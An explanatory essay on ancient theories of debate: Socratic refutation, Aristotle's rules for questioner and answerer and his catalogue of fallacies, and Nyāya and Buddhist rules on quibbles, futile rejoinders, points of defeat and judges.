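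Perhaps there is no single method to defend. In 2002 Brickhouse and Smith argued that modern scholars had invented "the Socratic elenchus", and that Socrates just does what everyone does when they try to argue well. They were commenting on essays in a collection on whether Socrates has a method. In a review titled *Does Socrates Have a Method?*, O'Connor sums up the book's answer as "No". One contributor, Harold Tarrant, shows that Plato seldom uses the word *elenchos* for what Socrates does. Another, Hayden Ausland, finds many of Socrates's moves in the courtroom speeches of the time.

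If they are right, no general theory will settle whether Socratic refutation reaches the truth. Some of Socrates' refutations may prove a thesis false and others may not, depending on how good the premises are. Readers would have to check each argument separately, as they would with any other philosopher.

### "Say what you believe"

When the sophist Protagoras offers to grant a point just to keep the discussion moving, Socrates angrily refuses. He says he wants to test "you and me", not an "if". He also demands that Callicles and Thrasymachus, his opponent in the first book of the *Republic*, say what they believe. Davidson finds this surprising, because people can learn from seeing that some statements conflict even if nobody believes them.

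But all these accounts of the elenchus depend on the rule. Vlastos's assumption A is about what people believe, so it doesn't cover a claim that Polus only pretends to accept. On Benson's account, a contradiction between claims that Polus doesn't believe would be no evidence that he lacks knowledge. Without the rule, the many conversations that Brickhouse and Smith appeal to would show only what people say in public, and Davidson's argument that most beliefs are true doesn't apply to insincere answers. Even if Socrates has no special method, he can't expect to change Polus's mind with premises that Polus rejects.

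The *Republic* seems to contain an exception to the rule that defenders must believe their admissions. Thrasymachus asks what difference it makes whether he believes what he has just said, and Socrates answers that it makes none. Benson replies that this remark is about the thesis Socrates is about to attack, not an admission. He adds that defenders must also recognise that they believe what they admit. Socrates thinks Polus already believes that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, because this follows from his other beliefs. But Socrates can't use that belief as a premise until he has led Polus to recognise it.

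The rule that answerers must say what they believe is hard to enforce in front of an audience, where an honest answer can be embarrassing. If Callicles is right, Polus broke it with his first admission. Callicles soon breaks it himself, openly agreeing to a point so that Socrates can finish his argument. A little later he says that Socrates seems to be right, but "I do not quite believe you". Socrates replies that he will if they examine the same questions more often and better. Medieval logicians avoided the difficulty by inventing games in which a defender only had to stay consistent, whatever he believed.

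A defender who contradicts himself has made a mistake somewhere, but the judge still has to find it. Ana's thesis about the well conflicted with her admission about the miller's family only if we assume that a cause of illness sickens everyone exposed to it. Nobody stated this assumption, and it was the only false statement of the three. If the council had written down all three and asked for evidence about each, somebody might have mentioned that the family boiled their water. Instead the council rejected Ana's thesis, because everyone had been arguing about it.

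## What rules did Aristotle give questioner and answerer?

Plato's pupil Aristotle wrote *Topics*, a handbook on arguing by question and answer. It describes three situations that call for different behaviour. A learner should always say what he thinks, because nobody is trying to teach him anything false. In a contest, the questioner must seem to make an impression by any means available, and the answerer must seem unaffected. In the third situation, people examine a question together. Greeks could already pay sophists to teach them how to win contests, but Aristotle writes that nobody had yet laid down what an answerer should aim at or grant in joint inquiry, so he tries to work it out himself.

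The answerer takes a thesis, and the questioner asks yes-or-no questions, trying to derive the contradictory of the thesis from the answers. He can ask "The good means this, doesn't it?" but not "What is the good?" The answerer tries to avoid the contradiction. If he can't, Aristotle wants him to make it clear that the fault is in the thesis and not in how he answered, since taking up a bad position is a different mistake from defending it badly.

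### A short game

Suppose Ana defends the thesis that a person can know what is good without knowing what is bad, and Ben questions her. This example is invented, but Ben's main move, asking about opposites in general, comes from Aristotle.

1. Ben asks whether anyone who knows what an odd number is also knows what an even number is. Ana says yes.
2. He asks the same about "double" and "half", and Ana says yes again.
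3. He asks whether people who know one of two opposites always know the other. Ana says no, because someone born blind knows blindness but not sight.
4. Ben withdraws cases of that kind. He asks whether the claim holds for opposites that people know by understanding them, not by experiencing them. Ana can't think of an exception, so she says yes.
5. He asks whether good and bad are opposites of this sort, and Ana says yes.

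Ben then states, rather than asks, that anyone who knows what is good also knows what is bad. Aristotle warns that if Ben asked and Ana said no, onlookers who hadn't followed the argument would think it had failed.

The third and fourth steps follow Aristotle's rules for generalisations. Ben has to offer several instances before he may demand a counterexample. Ana must then either grant the generalisation or say where it fails, and Aristotle calls her ill-tempered if she blocks it without offering an objection. She generally can't claim that the case in dispute is the exception, unless it is the only thing of its kind, as two is the only even prime. If she finds a counterexample, Ben should set it aside and generalise over what remains.

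This rule assigns the burden of proof, since a few instances never prove a generalisation. It stops an answerer from saying "not always" for ever, but it also means that Ana can lose because she didn't think of an exception in time. Aristotle even advises questioners to use generalisations with no objection "on the surface". Ana's best chance to object was at the fifth step, where she could have said that people learn what is bad only by suffering it.

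### Which premises to grant

A questioner's premises should be *endoxa*, or accepted opinions. Aristotle counts an opinion as accepted if everyone holds it, or most people, or the wise (all of them, most of them or the most famous). Some opinions are more accepted than others, and a good argument moves from the more accepted to the less. The questioner's conclusion is always the opposite of the thesis, so the answerer knows from the start what he should grant:

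| The thesis is | The questioner's conclusion is | The answerer should grant |
|---|---|---|
| generally rejected | generally accepted | only accepted premises that are more accepted than the conclusion |
| generally accepted | generally rejected | all accepted premises, and any others that people reject less than the conclusion |
| neither | neither | all premises that seem true, and any others that are more accepted than the conclusion |

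Every row applies the same test, which is whether the premise is more accepted than the conclusion.

An answerer who defends his own view uses his own judgement as the standard. If he defends somebody else's view, he answers as that person would. Aristotle's example is the claim that good and evil are the same, which he credits to the philosopher Heraclitus. Even if the defender of this claim believes that contraries can't belong to the same thing at the same time, he should not grant it, because Heraclitus wouldn't. Socrates insisted that people say what they believe, whereas Aristotle lets them answer on behalf of someone they disagree with. But he also warns answerers against defending theses such as "doing injustice is better than suffering it", because listeners will think they mean it and hate them. Polus defended this thesis against Socrates.

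An answerer with a sound thesis should grant even implausible premises because, as Dow (2021) explains in *Dialectic, Persuasion and Science in Aristotle*, the discussion should bring out the best case for the questioner's conclusion. Everyone can then compare the thesis with the premises that contradict it. If the premises are weaker, the thesis survives, even though the questioner has completed his argument.

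A questioner can follow the rule and still prove very little. Suppose Ana's thesis has a 50% chance of being true, and Ben uses two unrelated premises, each with a 60% chance, that together contradict it. Both premises pass Aristotle's test, but by the same calculation as for the elenchus, they lower the thesis's chance of being true only to about 39%.

Aristotle also tells the answerer to comment on the premises he is offered. If a premise is accepted and relevant, he should say so, and add that the thesis collapses if he grants it. If a relevant premise is absurd, he should admit that the conclusion would follow from it, but refuse to grant it. He can grant an irrelevant premise that people don't accept, but he should say that they don't, so that he doesn't look like a simpleton. Aristotle says that an answerer who does this makes his concessions "with his eyes open". His comments also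 help a judge see which premises the argument depends on.

### Hiding the plan

While the answerer points out where the argument is going, the questioner tries to hide it. Ben did this when he asked about numbers before he mentioned good and bad. Aristotle also suggests proving the premises of one's premises first, mixing up the order of the questions, and leaving the most important one until last. He admits that such concealment serves only the contest, but thinks it is necessary when arguing against another person, because an answerer who foresees the conclusion may refuse premises that are true and familiar. A philosopher who inquires alone doesn't have this problem, and may even want premises as close to the question as possible.

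Some concealment helps people find the truth. For example, Aristotle tells the questioner to leave it unclear whether he wants a yes or a no, because people are then more willing to say what they think. Medical researchers have a similar reason for not telling patients whether they received the real drug or a placebo.

Other tactics are harder to defend. Aristotle advises the questioner to object to his own argument occasionally, because answerers are less guarded with someone who seems impartial. He also recommends padding the argument with unnecessary points, because the added detail makes the fallacy hard to find, as it does in false geometrical figures. He wants listeners to hear the conclusion and still ask, "Well, but why is that?"

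Later in the same book, though, he calls it a fault when a long argument conceals the ground it depends on. A questioner could follow both pieces of advice by hiding his plan until the last answer and then laying out the whole argument. The answerer would have answered honestly, and the judge could check the steps. But a questioner who wants listeners to stay puzzled has no reason to lay out the argument.

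### The common task

Aristotle compares argument to shared work, in which anyone who hinders the common task is a bad partner. A questioner hinders it by asking contentious questions, and an answerer hinders it by refusing to grant what is obvious or to understand the question. People who argue only to win have no common task, because they can't both win.

Aristotle distinguishes criticism of an argument from criticism of the person making it, because a good argument depends on both participants. An argument is faulty if, for instance, its conclusion doesn't bear on the thesis, or its premises are less credible than what they are supposed to prove. But the questioner may still have done as well as anyone could, if the answerer refused every premise that would have supported a better argument. Aristotle says it is sometimes necessary to attack the speaker instead of the position when an answerer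 watches for every useful premise in order to refuse it and becomes abusive.

A judge who accepts this distinction has to rule on the thesis and the debaters' conduct separately. Otherwise an answerer gains from being stubborn, because nobody has refuted him.

Aristotle allows good partners to use false premises. They argue for practice and to test each other, so a questioner sometimes has to attack a true thesis, which he can't validly refute without at least one false premise. Aristotle also points out that some people believe a falsehood more firmly than the truth. A questioner who wants to correct another of such a person's errors may do better to start from that falsehood.

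These rules depend on a willing partner, and Aristotle advises against arguing with just anyone. He says that if somebody will try anything to avoid seeming beaten, it is fair to try anything in return, but it isn't good form. He adds that even people who practise together can't avoid contentious argument.

### Foul fighting

In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle lists five aims of people who argue only to win. In order of preference, they want to refute the answerer, show that he is committing a fallacy, lead him into a paradox, make him speak ungrammatically, or make him babble by repeating himself. Merely appearing to achieve any of these is enough for them. Bad grammar and repetition have no bearing on whether a thesis is true, but they can embarrass its defender in front of a crowd.

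Aristotle lists thirteen ways to produce a false refutation, six of which depend on language. One of the six is ambiguity, as in this argument:

1. What needs to be is good.
2. Evils need to be.
3. So evils are good.

In the first line "needs to be" means "ought to exist", and in the second it means "is inevitable". If the phrase means the same thing in both lines, one of them is false.

The fallacy of the consequent turns "if A, then B" into "if B, then A", and it doesn't need an ambiguous word. Rain makes the ground wet, so people who see wet ground suppose that it has rained. Aristotle says that speakers use the same trick to accuse a man of adultery because he dresses smartly or wanders about at night, though many innocent men do these things too. Suppose that 20 men in 1,000 are adulterers, and that half of the adulterers and a tenth of the other men wander about at night. Then 108 men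 wander about at night, and only 10 of them, or about 9%, are adulterers. That is still higher than the 2% among all the men, which helps to explain why the argument persuades people.

Ben's slide from "the whole cause" to "the cause" is also on Aristotle's list, under dropping a qualification.

Aristotle holds that all thirteen fall short of the definition of a refutation. A real refutation contradicts what the answerer meant, not just the word he used, in the same respect and at the same time. It follows necessarily from what he granted, without assuming the point in dispute. People miss the failure because the differences between a false refutation and a real one are small. Experts miss it too, and Aristotle says that non-experts often catch them out because the experts can't draw the right distinction. So a false refutation doesn't show that the answerer is ignorant.

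Aristotle rejects the idea of requiring questioners to announce any double meaning in their questions, since a questioner may not have noticed the ambiguity, and explaining it is a teacher's job. The answerer therefore has to catch it.

Aristotle calls contentious argument "foul fighting in disputation", and compares those who practise it to athletes who will do anything to win. Those who argue this way for victory are eristic, and those who do it for a reputation that will earn them money are sophists. Both use the same arguments, so one argument can be eristic because it aims at apparent victory and sophistical because it aims at apparent wisdom. *Dialectic And Eristic* notes that Aristotle is describing how people "generally" regarded such arguers, so he may be recording the usage of his time. It also cites Louis-André Dorion's view that people sometimes used the words as synonyms.

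Aristotle also defines contentious arguments without mentioning these motives, which a judge can't observe. In such an argument, either the conclusion only seems to follow or the premises only seem to be accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Logic* gives an ancient example of the second kind: you have whatever you haven't lost, and you haven't lost horns, so you have horns. The argument is valid, but nobody who thinks for a moment accepts its first premise, because people can't lose what they never had. A judge can apply this definition to a transcript, as with Plato's test of whether a speaker argues from a word alone.

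### A game, an exercise or a method?

Scholars disagree about what Aristotle's rules were for. Aristotle says the *Topics* is useful for training, casual encounters and the philosophical sciences.

*Aristotle's Logic* describes a stylised exchange in the Academy, Plato's school, apparently with judges or scorekeepers. The main evidence is the *Topics*, which refers to procedures as if its readers already knew them. Aristotle could still be the first to say how an answerer should behave in joint inquiry, as he claims, because people can know how to play a game without agreeing on what counts as playing well.

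Robin Smith, who translated part of the *Topics*, compares these exchanges to fencing, which began as training for sword fights but has an interest of its own. Dow finds them closer to soldiers' target practice, because Aristotle judges players by the same merits that matter in real inquiry. G. E. L. Owen and later Terence Irwin went further, placing dialectic at the heart of Aristotle's philosophical method. They could point to his remark that dialectic offers a path to the first principles of every science, which the science itself cannot prove. *The Nature And Purpose Of Dialectic* (2010) also gives dialectic the serious purpose of testing claims to knowledge rather than convincing a particular audience.

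Much of this dispute depends on what makes an opinion accepted. *Aristotle's Logic* takes accepted opinions to be just what people of a given type will grant, and a skilled questioner keeps lists of them. On this reading, a refutation shows only that the answerer's statements conflict, much as Benson says of the elenchus. Dow, following Robert Bolton, thinks that the more accepted an opinion is, the more weight it has as evidence. Dow notes that in the *Rhetoric* Aristotle also calls an accepted opinion "that which is similar to the truth." If Dow is right, Aristotle has what Vlastos wanted for Socrates, a reason to give up the thesis and keep the admissions. But that reason is only as good as common opinion. Almost everyone in Aristotle's day accepted that the earth stands still, and a questioner limited to accepted premises would have had trouble correcting them.

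In *Antilogic*, Castelnérac and Marion (2013) look for older contests behind Aristotle's rules and propose ten rules for Greek debating games of the fifth and fourth centuries BCE. The questioner wins if he derives a contradiction from the answerer's commitments, and otherwise the answerer wins. Under what Castelnérac and Marion call the "Socratic Rule", the questioner may not add any statement of his own. Other rules limit the length of a game and forbid delaying tactics and fallacies.

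Castelnérac and Marion call their conclusions "rather conjectural", partly because the earlier handbooks are lost. They draw the rules mostly from Plato and from Aristotle, who may have altered the practice he described. The rules' resemblance to Aristotle's is therefore expected, and is weak evidence about earlier players.

They also argue that philosophers who used these games for inquiry played at least twice, once against a thesis and once against its denial. This would expose a questioner like Euthydemus, who could refute both. Aristotle keeps part of this practice when he advises people to look for arguments on both sides of every thesis, and to argue with themselves if they have no partner. Once they see what follows from each side, he says, they only have to choose correctly, though this takes natural ability.

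Castelnérac and Marion quote a Greek medical writer who had heard people in the older contests debate whether human beings are made of air, fire, water or earth. He complains that the same man never won three times in a row before the same audience, and that victory went to whoever spoke most glibly. He thought a speaker who really knew the answer ought to win every time. Even a speaker who won 80% of his debates would win three in a row about half the time.

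## Why did Nyāya philosophers allow tricks in some debates?

Nyāya philosophers in India allowed tricks in their two kinds of debate for victory because winning could sometimes protect the truth. They were more permissive than Aristotle, who thought it fair to try anything against an opponent who would try anything himself, but considered it bad form.

The school's founding text, the *Nyāyasūtra*, consists of very short statements traditionally attributed to the sage Gautama. Vātsyāyana wrote the earliest surviving commentary on it in about the fourth century CE, and Uddyotakara later wrote a commentary on Vātsyāyana's. Around 900, Jayanta Bhaṭṭa, a philosopher and playwright in Kashmir, also discussed the *Nyāyasūtra*'s rules for debate.

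### Three kinds of debate

The *Carakasaṃhitā*, an early medical text, already described friendly and hostile debate. In *Qualities of a Good Debater in the Ancient Indian Argumentation Theory*, Sudo quotes its description of a good partner for friendly debate, who is learned, even-tempered and open to persuasion. Hostile debate was also useful, because a teacher who reveals his secrets to a devoted pupil one at a time blurts them all out when he is excited and wants to win.

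Sasaki, in *Dharmakīrti’s Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic*, translates the advice on tactics. If the rival is undistinguished and the audience is ignorant but friendly or neutral, the physician should speak in long, tangled sentences full of scripture, laugh at him and give him no chance to talk. If the rival persists, the physician can tell him to go and study for another year. But the wise don't recommend these methods against a superior opponent, and nobody should enter a hostile debate before a prejudiced audience.

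In the medical text, *vāda* means hostile debate. Gautama used the word for debate between people who want the truth. His three definitions, which Prets (2003), in *Parley, Reason and Rejoinder*, summarises, are roughly these:

- **Vāda.** Two parties take up opposing theses. Each supports his own and attacks the other's, using sources of knowledge, such as perception and inference, and *tarka*, which tests a thesis by asking what would follow from it. They state their arguments in five parts and don't contradict settled doctrine.
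- **Jalpa.** The parties do all this, but they may also use quibbles, futile rejoinders and points of defeat.
- **Vitaṇḍā.** This is like jalpa, except that one party attacks the other's thesis without establishing a thesis of his own.

The party who speaks first is the *vādin*, or defender, and the one who answers is the *prativādin*, or challenger. A typical argument in five parts runs as follows:

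1. Thesis: sound is not eternal.
2. Reason: it arises from an effort.
3. Example: a pot arises from an effort, and it is not eternal.
4. Application: sound is like the pot in this respect.
5. Conclusion: so sound is not eternal.

People cared about this thesis because some defenders of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, believed that the words of the Vedas had always existed.

Vāda could be tough on both parties. In *Nyaya philosophy*, translated by Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya (1967), Vātsyāyana explains that a debate isn't vāda if both sides only support their own theses and never criticise each other's. The exchange continues until one claim is no longer defended and the other still stands. Jayanta added that people who enter a vāda without doubts may develop them partway through because the other side's reasons are strong. In jalpa, a debater would try to hide such a doubt.

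Gautama expected people to hold friendly debates with pupils, teachers, fellow students and others who feel no envy. Andrew Nicholson takes teacher and pupil to be the model for vāda, or truth-seeking debate. But Keating (2021), in *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*, argues that rivals can also debate this way if both accept rules about what counts as a good reason. He points to Jayanta's play *Much Ado About Religion*, in which a Buddhist monk and a student from a rival school debate before an audience, and Jayanta calls their debate a vāda. So Nyāya philosophers didn't need to allow tricks just to have serious debates between rivals.

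### A fence of thorns

Gautama says that jalpa and vitaṇḍā protect a person's grasp of the truth, as thorny branches put around seedlings protect the young plants. Vātsyāyana admits that people enter hostile debate wanting to win rather than learn, but says they do it to defend knowledge, not for profit, honour or fame.

Jayanta imagined a case in which a teacher might need such a fence. A conceited stranger walks into the teacher's hermitage and sneers, in front of his pupils, that logic is for simpletons and has nothing to do with liberation, the escape from rebirth that Nyāya philosophers considered the highest good. The pupils are confused, and the teacher can't remember the proper proof. If he does nothing, they will say that a visiting sage defeated their famous teacher, and others will hear of it and leave the right path. Jayanta concludes that the teacher should defeat the stranger,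 even by cheating.

His argument seems to be this:

1. Some people hold true beliefs that they can't yet defend.
2. If they see somebody defeat their teacher, they will give these beliefs up.
3. The teacher sometimes can't find a sound reply in time.
4. A trick can save him from defeat.
5. Keeping the pupils on the path to liberation matters more than being fair to a stranger.

A teacher with false beliefs could use the same argument, as long as he thought they were true. When two schools contradict each other, at least one of them is defending a false belief. Bhāsarvajña, a Nyāya philosopher of about the tenth century, warned that without the thorns, wild animals such as Buddhists would eat the sprout of knowledge. The *Upāyahṛdaya*, an early Buddhist manual that survives in Chinese, likewise compares writing about debate to planting thorns around mango trees, and says the purpose is to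 protect the Buddha's teaching.

If every school uses tricks to defend its doctrine, the tricks can save more false doctrines than true ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 100 schools each have a central doctrine, that 50 of these doctrines are true, and that a stranger challenges each school. In honest debate, the strangers defeat 40 of the false doctrines and 10 of the true ones, and the pupils abandon them. That leaves 40 true doctrines and 10 false ones, so 80% of the survivors are true. Now suppose that teachers who are about to lose use a trick that works half the time. The tricks save 5 true doctrines and 20 false ones, which leaves 45 true and 30 false, so only 60% of the survivors are true.

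Vātsyāyana and Uddyotakara say that hostile debate is for people who do not yet know the truth and are still striving for it. Such people can't be sure that what they are protecting is true, even if they reply that they have already tested it in vāda. Jayanta's teacher has a better excuse, because he once knew the proof and has only forgotten it. His trick does little harm if he gives his pupils the proof as soon as he remembers it.

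The trick may also fail, and if the stranger spots it, the pupils will see their teacher beaten and caught cheating. Bimal Krishna Matilal, a modern philosopher who wrote about these debates, thought that nobody in their right mind would use a false rejoinder against a flawless argument, because it only exposes the person who uses it. Even a trick that works may hurt the pupils later. They may repeat the bad argument to a better opponent, or notice the flaw themselves and come to distrust all arguments, as Socrates feared. A teacher might do better to explain in advance that a person can be right and still lose an argument.

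Later Nyāya philosophers narrowed the permission to use tricks. Vācaspati Miśra, in about the tenth century, had in mind a debater who faces an arrogant or greedy enemy of the Vedas and can't think of a proper objection. Bhāsarvajña wrote that people who seek liberation should avoid debates for victory. But he allowed them to take part, for the good of others and to protect the sprout of knowledge, if someone who wants to win provokes them and they can't get out of it.

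The tricks may be older than the justification for them. Keating reports Nicholson's view that the *Nyāyasūtra* contains an older manual for winning debates, which commentators found increasingly hard to reconcile with the search for truth and liberation. Preisendanz (2000), in *Debate and Independent Reasoning vs. Tradition*, argues that the passage about thorns also came from another text on debate, since its names for the kinds of debate don't match Gautama's definitions. This history would explain why philosophers devoted to knowledge had a list of tricks to defend, though it doesn't refute their argument for allowing them.

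Dharmakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher, rejected the defence completely. If debaters may protect the truth with quibbles, he asked, why not with fingernails, slaps and weapons, or by setting the opponent on fire? In his *Vādanyāya*, he says that good people protect the truth by giving sound proofs and exposing unsound ones, and that without doing so they establish nothing, however much they torment the other side.

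The comparison with violence exposes a gap in the argument, because the aim of protecting the truth doesn't explain why a debater may use tricks but not violence. The comparison is unfair in one way, though, since quibbles don't physically hurt anyone. Dharmakīrti's other point, that tricks don't establish anything, is less damaging to Jayanta's case, because the teacher Jayanta describes only wants to stop his pupils from leaving. Dharmakīrti can reply that a sound argument gives learned people a firm basis for belief even if the opponent never accepts it, but Jayanta was worried about pupils who weren't learned yet.

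Sasaki thinks the criticism had some effect. Dharmakīrti said that good people debate to benefit others, and Bhāsarvajña later gave the same purpose for entering hostile debate, though he still allowed tricks in it.

### Can somebody refute without a thesis?

In vitaṇḍā, one party attacks without having to prove anything. Jayanta thought that such a debater still has a thesis, because attacking a thesis implies its opposite, just as talk of "one hand" implies another hand. The debater offers no support for that opposite thesis. Dharmakīrti rejected vitaṇḍā on the grounds that there can be no dispute where somebody accepts nothing.

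Nāgārjuna, a Buddhist of about the second century CE, is the best-known Indian philosopher to say that he had no thesis. He argued that all things are empty, meaning that nothing has a nature independent of other things. Opponents objected that his statement must then be empty too, so it couldn't refute anything. Nāgārjuna replied that the objection would apply if he had a thesis, but he had none. In the twelfth century, Śrīharṣa attacked Nyāya definitions of knowledge and its sources in a similar way. Opponents said he couldn't begin to debate without accepting that there are sources of knowledge. He answered that debaters need to agree only on the rules of debate.

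Jayanta's remark about hands is hasty. Ben could question whether the well caused the fever without believing that the well was harmless. Showing that Ana's reasons are weak wouldn't show that her thesis is false.

Staying neutral is harder after deriving a contradiction from a thesis, since a contradiction normally shows that the thesis is false. A debater like Nāgārjuna can say that he used only his opponent's premises and standards of proof, and that the opponent has to decide which of them to give up. This position is coherent, and it closely resembles Benson's account of what Socrates did. But if the debater then tells the audience that all things are empty, he seems to be asking them to believe it, and they can fairly ask why they should.

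A debater can still be honest when he refutes a thesis without stating one of his own. According to Keating, at least one early Nyāya philosopher, Sānātani, accepted that people could look for the truth in a debate where only one side states a thesis. Gautama himself allows friendly debate without a counter-thesis. A pupil, for example, may doubt what his teacher says but have nothing to put in its place. Vitaṇḍā is unfair because it combines tricks with the freedom not to state a thesis. The attacker can say almost anything against his opponent but states no thesis that the opponent can attack in return.

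### Quibbles and futile rejoinders

A quibble (*chala*) attacks a meaning that the speaker didn't intend. Gautama lists three kinds:

- A **verbal quibble** uses an ambiguous word. The Sanskrit word *nava* means both "new" and "nine". When somebody says that a boy has a new blanket, the quibbler objects that the boy has only one blanket, not nine.
- A **generalising quibble** stretches a remark into a universal rule. Somebody says that learning is to be expected in a brahmin, a member of the priestly class. The quibbler replies that a brahmin who never studied must then be learned too.
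- A **figurative quibble** takes a figure of speech literally. Somebody says that the stands are shouting, and the quibbler objects that only the people on them can shout.

Ben turned "the whole cause" into "the cause", which is close to a generalising quibble. Keating notes that in Nyāya even an honest misreading counts as a quibble. This means the judge doesn't have to guess what the debater was thinking, and the speaker can correct the misreading just by saying which meaning he intended. The context usually confirms it.

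A futile rejoinder (*jāti*) is an objection based on a mere similarity or difference. Gautama's text lists 24 of them. Prets (2001), in *Futile and False Rejoinders, Sophistical Arguments and Early Indian Logic*, works through an example from Vātsyāyana about the self:

| | Defender | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | The self moves. | The self does not move. |
| Reason | It is a substance with properties that cause motion. | It is a substance that is present everywhere. |
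| Example | A clod of earth has such properties, and it moves. | Ether is present everywhere, and it does not move. |
| Application | The self is like the clod. | The self is like ether. |
| Conclusion | So the self moves. | So the self does not move. |

The challenger then says that the defender has given no reason to prefer the first argument to the second. The standard Nyāya diagnosis is that the challenger relies on a resemblance, and almost anything resembles almost anything else in some way. An animal is a cow because it has the nature of a cow, not because it has horns like a cow. To prove that the self doesn't move, the challenger would have to show that whatever is everywhere is also motionless.

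But the same criticism applies to the defender, who also offered only one example. Prets therefore argues that the early rejoinders weren't futile. They raised a good question about the link between reason and conclusion, and he thinks they led Indian logicians to explain that link better. The example itself supports Prets, because something that is already everywhere has nowhere to move to, and Nyāya philosophers themselves believed that the self doesn't move. The *Upāyahṛdaya* accepts twenty such rejoinders as valid refutations.

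Other rejoinders are closer to tricks. In one, the challenger says that if sound is like a pot, the defender must also prove that the pot isn't eternal, because similar things must be treated alike. If debaters had to prove every example, no argument could start. But Prets thinks even this rejoinder raises a fair question about whether the example is relevant.

### The six-step exchange

At the end of the list of rejoinders, Gautama's text describes a debate that goes wrong. Vātsyāyana fills it in with the argument about sound:

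1. The defender says that sound is not eternal, because it arises from an effort, like a pot.
2. The challenger says that this is inconclusive. An effort sometimes only reveals what was already there, so sound might be eternal after all.
3. The defender replies that the challenger's objection is just as inconclusive.
4. The challenger replies that the defender's answer has the same fault.
5. The defender says that the challenger has now accepted the charge against his own objection, since he only returned it. This is a point of defeat.
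6. The challenger says that the defender did exactly that in step 3.

By the end, neither side is discussing sound. Vātsyāyana faults both sides because the first two positions are inconclusive, the next two accept the opponent's criticism, and the last two only repeat what came before. Vācaspati says that Gautama included the exchange to show students what to avoid.

The debate could have gone well if the defender had answered the objection in step 2. Effort can reveal something only if it already existed and was hidden. Digging, for example, reveals water that earth was covering. Vātsyāyana argues that nothing was covering the sound before the speaker made it, so the effort must have produced it. A believer in eternal sound could dispute this, but the two sides would then be arguing about the real question of whether anything hides sounds.

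So the trouble begins with the defender's reply in step 3, not with the challenger's objection. "Yours is just as bad" may well be true, but it doesn't repair the defender's argument. The challenger can also give the same answer back, and each further reply takes the debaters further from the thesis. A judge who scores by unanswered charges would give the point to whoever spoke last.

A similar exchange in the *Upāyahṛdaya* ends differently. The defender argues that the self is eternal because nobody produced it. The challenger raises a doubt, and the defender complains that people could raise the same kind of doubt against any proof about such matters. The Buddhist author gives the victory to the challenger, because the defender needed to give a reason that would remove the doubt and didn't. This puts the burden of proof on the defender, whereas Vātsyāyana blames both parties for how they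 argued. The author probably also favoured the challenger because Buddhists don't believe in an eternal self.

### Twenty-two points of defeat

A debater lost when he committed a point of defeat (*nigrahasthāna*) and his opponent caught him. There are 22 on Gautama's list, and they fall into four groups:

| Kind of fault | Points of defeat |
|---|---|
| Logic | damaging one's own thesis; changing the thesis; giving a reason that contradicts it; disowning it; changing the reason; contradicting a doctrine one has accepted; using a defective reason |
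| Relevance | changing the subject; adding an unnecessary reason or example; repeating oneself |
| Clarity | making meaningless sounds; being unintelligible; stringing together unconnected words; putting the parts of an argument in the wrong order; leaving a part out |
| Procedure | failing to restate the opponent's argument; failing to understand it; having no reply; breaking off the debate; answering a charge only by returning it; overlooking the opponent's fault; alleging a fault that isn't there |

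For example, a debater argues that sound, like a pot, isn't eternal because people perceive it with their senses. His opponent objects that people also perceive what all cows have in common, and that this is eternal. The debater replies, "Then let the pot be eternal too," which damages his own thesis because his example now supports the other side. Another debater changes the subject by giving a reason and then explaining the grammar of the word "reason".

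Some of the procedural faults work well as rules against cheating. A debater can lose for failing to restate an argument that the audience has understood and his opponent has stated three times, which makes it harder to win by attacking something the opponent never said. Debaters can also lose for letting a real fault pass or for alleging a false one, so they have reason to watch each other closely and accuse each other carefully. A debater would expose his own mistake by complaining that his opponent had missed it, so Vātsyāyana leaves it to the assembly to point this out when somebody asks who has lost. These rules also bind a debater in vitaṇḍā who defends no thesis, since he can still make a false accusation.

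Other faults penalize people for being slow or nervous, which has little to do with the truth, so most points of defeat don't apply in vāda. Vātsyāyana found permission for a few in the wording of Gautama's definition. It says the parties must not contradict settled doctrine, and he inferred that they may point out defective reasons, such as one that contradicts the speaker's own thesis. It also says they must argue in five parts, so he let them object when somebody leaves a part out or adds an unnecessary reason or example. Uddyotakara instead read the phrase about settled doctrine as referring to the point of defeat for contradicting a doctrine one has accepted.

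Jayanta sided with Vātsyāyana and explained the purpose of the restriction. Someone who is momentarily embarrassed and can't think what to say hasn't lost a vāda. The other party should point out an accidental mistake, because otherwise the conclusion wouldn't be fully justified, but then they should carry on. Keating takes Jayanta to mean that the debate ends only when somebody has abandoned his thesis. Aristotle also separated faults in an argument from faults in the person arguing, but Jayanta used the distinction to decide when a debate is over.

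Udayana, an eleventh-century Nyāya philosopher, sorted all 22 faults into those that never happen, those that happen but that nobody should mention, those that a debater should just point out, and those that end the debate. Sudo suggests that Udayana was responding to Buddhist criticism.

Dharmakīrti had reduced the list to two. The defender is at fault if he doesn't state what proves his thesis, or states something that isn't part of the proof. The challenger is at fault if he doesn't point out a real fault, or alleges one that isn't real. Tibetan monks later built much of their debating practice on his logic.

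Sasaki gives the example of a defender who states a correct proof but can't explain why the challenger is wrong to allege a fault in it. Gautama lists such a false allegation as a point of defeat, but the defender has to catch it. Dharmakīrti says explicitly that if he doesn't, nobody has won. The defender has left the challenger's mistake uncorrected, so he hasn't made the truth clear, which is the only way he can win. The challenger can win only by removing a misunderstanding, and he has added one instead.

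This reform makes it much harder to win on a technicality, and it gives a debater no credit for merely avoiding defeat. It also makes judging harder. Anybody can notice that a debater has fallen silent or repeated himself, but a judge must understand the proof to tell a real fault from an imaginary one.

### Judges and presiding officials

Early writers on debate mention an audience, and judges appear only gradually. Uddyotakara held that people who debate for profit, honour or fame need judges, but a teacher and pupil don't. Vācaspati agreed, though he would let judges stay if they happened to arrive at a friendly debate. Bhāsarvajña counted four components of a debate: the defender, the challenger, the judges and a presiding official.

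Varadarāja, a Nyāya philosopher of about the twelfth century, described these judges. Both parties must accept them. They must know both parties' doctrines, be free from passion and hatred, and be able to understand, remember and explain what others say. There must be an odd number of them, and at least three. The judges and the debaters must all accept the presiding official. He might be a king, who could honour the winner.

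Udayana gave the judges five duties:

1. They settle the procedure and style of the debate.
2. They decide who speaks first.
3. They assess the merits and faults of both sides.
4. They make the loser aware that he has lost.
5. They explain the result to the public.

The last two are useful even if everybody already knows who won, because the loser and the audience can learn from understanding why he lost.

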